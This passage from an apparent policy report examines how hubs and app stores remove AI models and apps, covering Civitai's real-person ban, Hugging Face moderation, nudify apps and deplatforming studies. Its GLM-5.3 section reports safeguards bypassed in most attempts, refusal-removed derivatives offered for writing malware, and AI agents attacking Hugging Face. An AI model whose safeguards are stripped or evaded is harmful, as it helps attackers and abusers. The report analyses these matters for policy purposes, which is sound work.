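The rule covered images, but a model of an actress's face can produce a portrait or pornography, depending on the prompt and on which other models the user combines it with. Human moderators reviewed a model's images in advance only if its uploader had marked it as representing a real person or a minor, and someone making sexual images of a neighbour had no reason to mark the model that way. Civitai also let users offer "bounties" for models of particular people.

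Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to go further. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai still lost its payment processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card* reports that the site would pause card payments from 23 May 2025, after which users could no longer buy memberships or the site's own currency.

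On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applies the ban "regardless of context or rating", whether the person is famous or private. Civitai described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", to be completed that week. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual*, Civitai also attributed the change partly to new rules in the United States and Europe.

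The new rule is much easier to apply than the old one because moderators still have to recognise that a model depicts a real person, but no longer have to guess what people will do with it. However, Civitai also lost models for harmless portraits and political satire. Researchers counted at least 50,000 deleted models. The vast majority depicted female celebrities, but 404 Media found two of Vladimir Putin among them.

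Civitai kept the banned models available to their uploaders for a short time before deleting them. This limits the rush for copies that a public warning can cause. But users had begun saving models earlier in May, when Civitai signalled that changes were coming, and they re-uploaded thousands to Hugging Face.

Those models had broken Civitai's rule but did not clearly break Hugging Face's. Hugging Face bans sexual content "created without explicit consent" but does not explicitly forbid models of a person's likeness. An uploader could argue that the file itself contains no sexual content, because the model generates it only when a user asks.

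Other hubs depend on card payments too. In July 2025 Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. It also blamed payment processors and called the restriction temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

### Licences, filters and public discussion

Gorwa and Veale sort the hubs' methods into four practices: limits on access, licences, automated moderation and open policy-making. Developers can write whatever licence terms they like, so licences are a less neutral basis for removal than they look, even though the hub only enforces terms that a developer has already chosen.

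In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models that could make China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. A Hugging Face co-founder justified one removal by saying that the licence of the underlying voice software forbids political use and that the company's own terms ban impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping But Not of* reports that very similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Hugging Face published one takedown request with parts blacked out, so outsiders could not tell whether a government, the software's developer or somebody else had complained. It published no request for another removed model. In 2021 GitHub had received a request about similar software, based on Chinese law, and apparently declined to remove the software worldwide.

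A developer can also change its terms after a hub has built a service on its models. In July 2025 Stability AI, which created the image model Stable Diffusion, banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in Civitai's own image generator.

Licences can also be hard to interpret. Some of the OpenRAIL licences, a family that Hugging Face has promoted, forbid undeclared realistic depictions of people, so a moderator has to decide whether a depiction is realistic enough to break the licence. Gorwa and Veale conclude that if developers leave enforcement to the hub, licences are just "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable" content moderation.

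Automated moderation works best on what a model produces on the hub's own machines. Civitai scans every uploaded image with software from Amazon that flags mature content. In 2023 users complained that Civitai's filters removed acceptable models and missed much worse ones, including some that depicted children. Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs could also scan model descriptions for telltale words and have staff look for harmful models. Both would cost money, and in 2023 Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees.

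Hugging Face still makes some of its moderation policy in public. According to its *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion. This lets the uploader respond and outsiders see the arguments, though the discussions of the Xi Jinping models disappeared along with the models. A public discussion can also draw attention to the model. When a researcher in the GPT-4chan thread wrote that the download no longer worked, another user replied with links to copies. Gorwa and Veale doubt that hubs can discuss every controversial case this way as they grow.

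### From a warning label to a closed account

A hub can act on a model in many ways without deleting it. Under Hugging Face's policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, staff who have reviewed a report may ask the uploader to change the model, make it less visible or tag it "Not for All Audiences". They may also restrict interactions, disable or remove the model, or suspend or close the account. The hub can also gate a model or stop running it on its own machines. Each of these measures disadvantages legitimate users in some way.

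| Measure | What it hinders | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Accidental use | Very little |
| Lower visibility | Casual discovery | An easy way to find the model; the uploader may not notice the change |
| Gating | Anonymous downloads | Privacy, time, and automated downloads that are not set up for it |
| Disabled inference | Use by people who cannot run the model themselves | The same access, for students or journalists without suitable hardware |
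| Deletion | New downloads from that hub | The model itself, and the chance to repeat research that used it |
| Account closure | Further uploads from that account | All the uploader's other models and datasets, including harmless ones |

Whether gating is a good compromise depends on who checks the applicants. When Gorwa and Veale studied model hubs, the hubs did not verify the contact details people gave, so Gorwa and Veale suspect that gating may be closer to "friction theatre" than to real prevention. For Meta's Llama 2, however, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list that Meta supplied. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model lacks the staff to vet applicants and has little reason to try.

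Disabling inference has the opposite problem, because it mostly affects people with little equipment or expertise. Anyone planning large-scale automated harassment or fraud will probably run the model elsewhere. Disabling inference makes more sense when the harm comes from occasional, impulsive use, such as when someone wants one fake nude of a classmate and wouldn't know how to install the software.

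Closing an account by mistake can remove years of unrelated work. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's policy sets no notice period and no deadline for answering complaints. Uploaders can contest a decision by emailing the company or going to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

### The GLM-5.3 removal, October 2026

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done for Anthropic, which found that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. However, a US government centre that assessed the model the same month also rated its cyber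 capabilities highly.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a refusal-removed version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that similar models were still available in November. The same uploader offered another refusal-removed GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. In the uploader's own tests, it refused 7.5% of harmful requests. A GLM-5.3 derivative from someone else was openly described as a tool for offensive security work. Its makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing). Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

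The relevant rule was in Hugging Face's public content policy, dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas captured that version again on 21 October 2026. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the policy as banning content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

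Night Heron, the fictional model that a crime writer retrained to produce violent scenes, is a hard case for this rule. Without its refusals, it might also explain how to break into a computer, but nobody would ordinarily say that its maker designed it for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". It affects requests about cooking, murder scenes and malware alike, so removing refusals does not by itself make a model "designed" for attack. The word fits better if the maker trained the model on attack material, or named and described it as a weapon, as with the version that Hugging Face deleted.

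The clause about generating malicious code could apply more broadly. If it covers any model that will write malware on request, it covers Night Heron. It would also cover the original GLM-5.3, which wrote malware after simple coaxing, and probably many other capable coding models on Hugging Face. The company is very unlikely to intend that. The clause appears beside bans on cryptocurrency mining and buying "likes", so its drafters may have been thinking of files that attack computers rather than models that help people attack them.

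The wording has also changed. In the August 2023 version, reproduced by Gorwa and Veale, "designed" described the code that the content transmitted or generated, but in the current version it describes the content itself. The focus is now on what a model's maker wanted rather than what the model can produce, so the uploader's own words are the best evidence.

Judging models by their stated purpose explains the October removal, but not why a model openly offered for offensive work stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported it, since the policy describes staff acting on reports. Hugging Face may also have considered the gate on the first uploader's other model sufficient. The company hasn't explained, so both reasons are guesses, and other uploaders have to guess too. To avoid removal, an uploader could delete the incriminating words and post the same file again.

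According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, Hugging Face reserves the right to act beyond its listed categories when developments in AI create new risks, so it does not have to rely on the word "designed". In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company also defends judging each case in context, because models change quickly and the harms they cause depend on circumstances. That is a fair reason for treating two models differently, but only if the company says what the difference was. If a hub applied GitHub's rule for hacking tools to models, it would probably leave every one of these derivatives online until people were abusing one on a very large scale.

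### What defenders and attackers gain

Weidmann claims that most demand for models with their refusals removed comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the report gives no figures. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is more critical of the hubs but accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

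In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Its security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack data, and the attempt failed, according to Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), a post on Hugging Face's site. The team then used GLM 5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI to fend off autonomous* (2026).

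The episode shows that safeguards can hamper a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for keeping models with their refusals removed available, because the team managed with a model that Z.ai itself had published. It supports keeping capable open-weight models available, which a hub can do while deleting derivatives that people advertise for crime.

Attackers can run any open-weight model on their own hardware, with no provider watching. Free models also save them the cost of buying purpose-built malicious ones, as Axios points out in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology whom 何 cites, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks.

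A derivative with its safety restrictions removed adds less danger if the original's safeguards were already weak. Axios reports that very basic tricks were enough to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.2, and Anthropic found much the same with GLM-5.3. With its restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one of Anthropic's tests, but an attacker who downloads such a derivative saves only some rewording and a few failed attempts. The original can already write working exploits for known browser flaws, and did so in 12% of attempts. Deleting a GLM-5.3 derivative while the original stays online therefore removes only a small part of the danger. Deleting a derivative of a model with strong safeguards would matter more, because the original would be much less useful to an attacker.

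Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he objects to offering finished models to everyone because of the scale. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals can be removed, said he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way that lets users customise a model without stripping out all its safeguards.

A hub could also compromise by limiting who gets access, for instance by reserving refusal-removed models for security professionals whose identity it has checked. In 2022, Hugging Face could not find a way to restrict GPT-4chan to researchers. In November 2026, it was still offering a refusal-removed GLM-5.3 to users who accepted the conditions on the model's page.

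## Case reports: app stores and AI apps

App stores review programs rather than the model weights behind them, so Apple or Google could approve the companion app built on the fictional Night Heron without learning which model it uses.

The February 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* requires developers to keep their servers running during review and give reviewers full access to the app. It also bans hidden features and downloading code that changes what the app does. These rules suit ordinary software better than hosted AI. If the developer gets the companion app approved with the original Heron, then switches to Night Heron on the server, the program on the phone stays the same and downloads no new code. Apple would have to test the app again to notice the difference.

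### iPhones, Android phones and other stores

In most countries, Apple's App Store is the only ordinary way to install an iPhone app. Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet", meaning they can offer a website instead. Android lets people install apps from other stores or directly from a file, so they can still install an app banned from Google's Play Store, though less easily.

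Apple allows alternative app marketplaces in the European Union and Japan, but it checks their apps against a shorter list of rules than it uses for its own store. The February 2026 version of that list included the ban on hidden features but not the ban on pornographic material, so a developer whose app Apple refused for sexual content could offer it through another marketplace in those places. In October Apple added one more rule to the list, a ban on apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026).

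### "Undressing" apps

Apple and Google both ban "undressing" or "nudify" apps, which make fake nudes as DeepNude did, but in 2026 they repeatedly removed such apps only after outsiders had found them. In January, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, counted 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Apple removed 28, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). A news report on the site techyes says that Apple later restored two and that Google suspended "several".

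In April, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported that the stores' search suggestions also led users to more nudify apps, and that 31 of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. In May, a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to sue both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group in the coalition.

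In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. In the letters, which focused on money, Chiu's office wrote that the companies had known for almost a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases, and warned of civil penalties, as InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports. Apple removed three apps and began closing their developers' accounts.

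Tech Transparency Project's third investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), tested what children could reach. Researchers created two accounts in each store for a fictional 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one account in each. They tried the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated photographs of women. Both stores blocked some explicit search terms, but the accounts could still get 135 apps capable of making sexual images. The stores base age ratings on what developers tell them, so a parent who blocks adult apps may not block these.

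The rise from about 100 apps in January to 135 in October does not show that the problem grew, because the October searches differed from January's and included general terms for photo editing. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, many of which must have been by people who only wanted to edit ordinary photos.

Some apps can produce nude images without advertising it. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 apps that put one person's face on another person's body. They gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures, varying sex and skin tone. Each pair had one picture of a clothed person and one of a nude body. All four swaps worked in 109 apps (70%). None of the apps described itself as a tool for making nudes, so a store that checks only for suspicious descriptions would miss them all.

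Thirty apps refused every swap, which shows that developers can build in a working filter. Another 16 refused some, and half of those failed only on people with darker skin. The failure rate was 80% on iPhones and 59% on Android. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rules may explain the gap, since Google required generative AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple had no rule specific to them. The two stores also attract different developers, so the comparison cannot prove this. The tests show that a store can check an AI app's behaviour without access to its weights.

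Apple tightened its App Store rules on 16 October 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*), three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Apps that carry users' content must now prevent and remove non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). A second new rule covers apps that developers misrepresent during review and then give a function such as undressing people in images. These developers can lose their accounts as well as the app.

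About two weeks later, WIRED reported on more than 400 linked apps and websites, many of which posed as everyday tools such as workout coaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), an installed app contacted a server, which selected either the harmless version or a hidden tool for making sexual deepfakes for that user. A reviewer who sees only the harmless version has no reason to reject it. Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, in which the nonprofit AI Forensics traced the network. Catching apps like these requires testing them after approval, under the same conditions as ordinary users.

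The stores still have an advantage over national regulators because the developers are in different countries. Among the Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, 18% came from developers in India, 14% from China, and only three apps from the United States. San Francisco would struggle to act against most of those developers, but it can write to Apple and Google.

### Grok and the threat of removal

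Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its AI model, Grok, to undress women in photographs posted there. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour. In January, US senators called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reported that Grok was still in both stores at the end of the month.

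Apple did, however, warn xAI that it would remove its Grok app if the abusive images continued, and it approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards, IT之家 reports. The approval shows that Apple was satisfied, which is weaker evidence that the safeguards worked than a measured fall in abusive images would be. Still, the threat may have achieved more than a ban would have, because people could have kept using X and Grok through a browser after a ban, whereas a safeguard on xAI's servers can also protect people from abuse by browser users.

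This kind of bargaining works only if the developer wants to stay in the store and can change its service. The maker of the Night Heron app could also respond by filtering requests on its server, even though it did not train the model. A developer who publishes dozens of disposable apps under different names has less to lose from any one removal.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its models through an app, which sends users' questions to the company's servers, and publishes weights that let anyone run the models elsewhere. European and South Korean privacy regulators acted against the app.

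In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores there. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February at the privacy regulator's urging and resumed them in April. By June, Taiwan and Australia were also taking action, according to The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025).

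The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025), Meike Kamp, acted more indirectly. On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop illegally transferring personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content through an EU legal notice procedure and left them to decide whether to block it.

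Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this turns the stores into quasi-judges of complicated privacy disputes. A store reviewer can check whether an app produces a fake nude, but cannot easily find out what happens to personal data on a server in China or whether the safeguards there meet European law. The forum also worries that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

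DeepSeek's weights stayed available for download throughout. This was not an enforcement failure, because Kamp objected to data transfers, and a person who runs the model at home sends no questions to DeepSeek. A German company could also run the weights on servers in Germany without making those transfers. But if a regulator objected to what the model itself could do, removing the app would leave that capability available to anyone with the weights.

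### What a removal reaches

Removal from an app store hurts mass-market services most, because they depend on people who search for an app, install it in seconds and pay through the store. Many would-be misusers are probably among these people, including the schoolchildren who make fake nudes of classmates, so removing this easy route could prevent real harm even if others remain.

Removing an app from a store doesn't necessarily stop people who already have it from using it. The Tech Transparency Project found that undressing apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores. These apps rely on servers that the stores don't control, so a store would need the hosting company's help to cut off installed copies, as with Parler.

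The stores also have little power over services that don't need a dedicated app. An undressing website opens in a phone's browser. A bot inside a messaging service works through an app that the store has approved for other reasons, so the store could only act against the bot by threatening to remove the whole messaging app. People who run a model on a home computer don't need either store.

### ICEBlock, and pressure on a lawful app

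Apple can use the same power against a lawful app. ICEBlock let iPhone users report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Apple removed it in October 2025 at the US government's request. ICEBlock had no Android version, and American iPhone users had no alternative marketplace, so Apple's decision alone kept new users from getting the app.

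US officials also demanded the removal of Eyes Up, an app that archives ICE activity. Its creator sued the government, and a judge found that the demands had probably violated the First Amendment, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). In November 2026 the government settled and agreed to stop pressing Apple and Meta to remove the app, and the judge's injunction became permanent, as Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports. The injunction restrains officials, but Apple can still refuse an app for its own reasons.

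The ICEBlock and Eyes Up cases matter for AI rules, even though neither app is an AI model, because a store that can quickly remove an undressing app can remove a politically inconvenient one just as quickly. Berlin's approach to DeepSeek protected better against abuse because Kamp first gave the company a chance to comply, then published the legal ground for the complaint. When an official simply demands a removal, the developer has much less to contest.

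### How developers can appeal

A developer whose app Apple rejects can reply to the reviewer and then appeal to Apple's App Review Board. *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, advises giving specific reasons why the app complies. Since 2021, developers have also been able to allege unfair treatment, including political bias, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2021). Developers get one appeal per rejected app, and submitting a new version closes the appeal, according to *How to appeal an App Store rejection*, a guide by Median, a company that helps businesses publish apps. A developer who loses an account for breaking Apple's code of conduct can submit a written plan for improvement. Google also accepts appeals and corrected versions, as it did with Parler.

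Vague rules make these appeals harder to win. Apple's guidelines borrow a judge's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it", to describe content that goes too far. In one rejection notice, Apple told a developer not to submit any service that "could be used to create" objectionable content. A literal reading would exclude almost every general image generator. Apple plainly doesn't apply the rule that way, so developers have to guess how much filtering is enough.

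Apple rejected 2.09 million of the 9.1 million submissions it reviewed in 2025, or nearly one in four, according to Median. Common reasons included crashes and missing privacy policies, so the total is a poor measure of safety enforcement. It also excludes apps that passed review, such as the undressing apps that outsiders reported.

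## Measurements of what happened after removal

Apple can count the apps it rejects and Civitai the models it deletes, but these counts don't show whether people kept using the same apps or models elsewhere. To measure that, researchers need usage figures from before and after a removal, including from the places where users might have gone. They have good figures of this kind for a few websites and some illegal services, but for AI models they have mostly counted copies of the models.

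### Kiwi Farms lost about half its activity

Cloudflare and other suppliers dropped the forum Kiwi Farms in late 2022. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (*No Easy Way Out*, 2023), who had been collecting its public posts for years, used data from July to December to compare its daily activity before and after Cloudflare acted on 3 September. They also tracked the forum's main rival and its channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and used traffic estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company.

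Publicity at first increased searches for Kiwi Farms sevenfold and its daily visitors by about 85%, though only for a few days. The forum then went down twice for about a week, in September and October. Users moved to Telegram each time and quickly came back once the forum worked again. There was no significant change at the rival forum. Overall, posts, active users and traffic on Kiwi Farms fell by about half.

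Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. Core members were the 9% of users who had written about 80% of the posts. The 87% probably overstates the effect of the removal. The two groups together include all 57,589 people who had posted since 2013, so many casual users must have left before Cloudflare acted. The halving of daily activity is more reliable because it compares the months just before and just after the removal.

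The fall may not have lasted. Vu and colleagues write that the forum recovered from further attacks after their study period and at some point returned to its level of activity "before the interruption", then moved mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. The campaign also attracted nearly 1,500 newcomers. An automated scoring tool rated their early posts as much more toxic than those of existing members.

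### Parler's users went to similar networks

Vu and colleagues could follow users only to places the researchers were already monitoring. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) had broader data for *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*. They used two Nielsen Company panels, whose members are paid to let software record the sites and apps they visit. The panels covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 phone users in the United States.

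The researchers selected people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 and matched them with similar people who had used other fringe networks, such as Gab or Rumble, but hardly any Parler. For each group, they calculated how the chance of visiting a network on a given day changed between December and the shutdown, which they dated from 11 January to 25 February 2021. They then subtracted the comparison group's change from the Parler group's. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the excitement after the attack on the Capitol. It assumes that the two groups' chances of visiting would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they did in December.

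On desktop computers, the chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points, while the chance of visiting other fringe networks rose by 10.9 points. On phones, the chance fell by 17.6 points for Parler and rose by 15.9 points for the others. The net change across all fringe networks, including Parler, was small and not statistically significant. These results come from 996 matched people during six unusually tense weeks, and they measure visits, not what people read or did.

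Parler users probably moved more readily than Kiwi Farms users because several other networks offered much the same service. Kiwi Farms had a decade of threads that its rival couldn't reproduce. A deleted AI model is more like Parler in this respect, since a copy on another hub works exactly as well as the original.

A removal can also change how a service operates when it returns. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that existing users' posts became less toxic after Parler changed its guidelines. These users shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, but more links to questionable sources overall.

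### The Daily Stormer's readership is hard to pin down

Squire (2023) wrote *Bad Gateway* for the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism. The report used two public rankings of the million most popular websites. Alexa's ranking was based largely on the browsing of people who had installed its browser extension. Cisco's Umbrella ranking counts requests to look up a site's address.

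The lists differ on the Daily Stormer. In Umbrella's data, the site's standing had fallen to a quarter or less of its former level by late November 2017, three months after its suppliers dropped it. In Alexa's data, two of its replacement addresses ranked almost as high as the original. Both lists show the site struggling from 2020, by which time it had changed its address about a dozen times. A 2021 analysis, cited in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, found that the Daily Stormer had lost more than half its traffic.

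A site's ranking doesn't measure how many readers it has, because the ranking also depends on other sites' traffic. The publisher's own figures are less reliable. In 2016 he claimed 4 million unique viewers, while the measurement company comScore often found too little traffic to report, according to Mother Jones (2016).

Squire also found that sites recovered faster when they had time to prepare. In 2015, 8chan's domain company let it redirect visitors to a new address, and it regained its ranking in less than a month. After the sudden cut-off in 2019, its successor never regained 8chan's ranking. Reddit had repeatedly warned a pro-Trump forum, which moved smoothly to its own website but attracted only about 20% as many users there. Squire recommends giving little notice of a permanent removal. With so few cases, however, it is hard to separate the effect of a warning from other differences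 between the sites.

### Police takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites

DDoS-for-hire sites will attack a target of the customer's choice for a few dollars. Police seizures of these sites are a useful comparison because researchers can count the attacks as well as visits to the sites.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of domain seizures. In December 2022 police seized the domains of 48 services, about half of those operating. More than half of the 48 came back, typically within a day. In May 2023 police seized the domains of 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, typically within two days.

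The services that returned had lost most of their customers, as their new web addresses received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Many customers seem not to have looked far for a replacement, since three-quarters of the IP addresses that connected to a seized site connected to only one such site.

Attacks fell much less. The researchers combined records from two networks of decoy machines that attackers mistake for usable servers, alerts from a security company, and totals the services published themselves. They compared weekly attacks over two years with what the trend and the season would predict. The first wave cut attacks by 20–40% for about six weeks at most, and the second had no clear effect. The 20–40% estimate may be too high, because attacks often dip around Christmas. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) likewise found only a temporary reduction in attack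 traffic after the FBI seized 15 such sites in December 2018.

The operation would have looked successful if measured only by visits to the seized services. Vu and colleagues suggest that new services took over the business or that customers found other ways to attack. They also describe a cheaper approach that worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought search advertisements warning people that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

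### Reach, activity, income and harm

Removal tends to look most effective in studies of reach, or how many people encounter something. Casual users come across a person or service on sites and apps they already use, and many don't follow it elsewhere. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) covers 165 bans of 101 influencers. After 12 months, attention to them was down 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia.

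Activity is harder to reduce, because the people who follow a banned service are usually its most committed users. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) reports that people banned from Twitter were more active on Gettr, a smaller network, than otherwise similar Gettr users who still had Twitter. The banned users had lost their main alternative, so they may have moved their time to Gettr without posting more in total.

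Video makers' income can rise while their audience shrinks, since a small but devoted audience can still donate more. In *Does Deplatforming Work?*, Klinenberg (2024) compared far-right video makers whom YouTube removed at different times to estimate how removal affected their earnings and audiences. Their weekly Bitcoin income rose by 30% and their views on BitChute, a rival site, by 50%, though the extra views did not make up for those lost on YouTube.

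Removal also raises a site's costs. SPLC's *Daily Stormer Website Goes Dark Amid Chaos* (2019) reports that the site's publisher asked readers for $11,000 in 2019 to keep its protection against attacks. Gab lost several suppliers after a mass shooting in 2018 and was offline for six days. The Social Science Research Council essay puts Gab's annual income at between $1.6 million and $4.5 million, much of which it spends on infrastructure that other companies cannot cut off. Removal may therefore lead a richer operator to become independent of outside suppliers, even though it ruins a small one.

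Harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to observe. Of the studies described here, only those on DDoS-for-hire measured it directly, and they found that it rebounded within weeks. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson looked for data on harassment outside Kiwi Farms, such as police reports, and found none they could use. Halving a forum's traffic might halve the harassment, or might leave it unchanged if the people who left were mostly readers.

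### From Civitai to Hugging Face

By July 2025, two months after Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Users had organised the copying on Discord, a chat service, where hundreds were still finding and sharing deleted models when 404 Media published its report.

An ordinary search of Hugging Face would have missed most of these models because the uploaders gave them generic names and nothing on their pages showed whom they depicted. 404 Media found them with the help of two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who had collected data from Civitai before the ban. Their list of deleted models gave each one's name, old location and hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. 404 Media checked the list against an index that the archivists kept outside Hugging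 Face.

Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so about one in ten had reappeared within two months. That is a minimum, because the count excludes copies missing from the archivists' index. It is also a poor measure of use. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, 10% of the files could account for most of the downloads.

About a week later, Transformer, an AI news site, found that the models were still up. It also found others explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, and one that targeted an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content of this kind. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some but left others up, including a video model whose description referred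 to a film the actress made at 15.

Hugging Face also left the main uploaders' accounts open, and a brief further search found many more such models from the same people. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and asked people to report it. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company looked for such models itself.

Some later accounts make Hugging Face look slower than the evidence shows. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) states that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests. In Transformer's report, five months is how long one model had been on the site, not how long the company had known about it. That model must therefore have gone up around February, before Civitai's ban, so it did not move there because of the ban. The stronger criticism is that Hugging Face had a list of addresses and acted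 on only part of it.

### Archives and foreign hubs

Volunteers also run archives that list models from many hubs and point users to surviving copies. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs, including one such archive and some Chinese hubs. They looked for image models that uploaders advertised for purposes that major hubs prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content or copyright infringement. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately, and 41% were copies that a hub had taken from elsewhere. About 12% were still available through the archive after their original hubs had banned them.

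The 41% depends heavily on that one archive, which supplied 8,318 of the 9,760 copies. On the other seven hubs, only about 9% of the harmful models were labelled as copies. A quarter of the archive's entries pointed to files stored on Hugging Face, and just 424 accounts had uploaded those files. Hugging Face could therefore disable those entries, at least for a while, by acting against those accounts.

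Some copying closely followed a rule change. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before it banned models of real people. The next day, the archive added nearly half of all the harmful models that Wang and colleagues date to April, all from Civitai. The timing suggests a reaction, but a one-day spike could also be a bulk import planned earlier. Uploaders also kept using Civitai, adding 451 harmful models there in April and 446 in May.

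*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 41 days of posts on a 4chan board where people request and share fake sexual images. Users shared links to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all through a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original hub at least once but were still available to download. Cui and colleagues counted only working links, so their sample could not include models that had disappeared completely, and the 63% figure is not the share of deleted models that survive.

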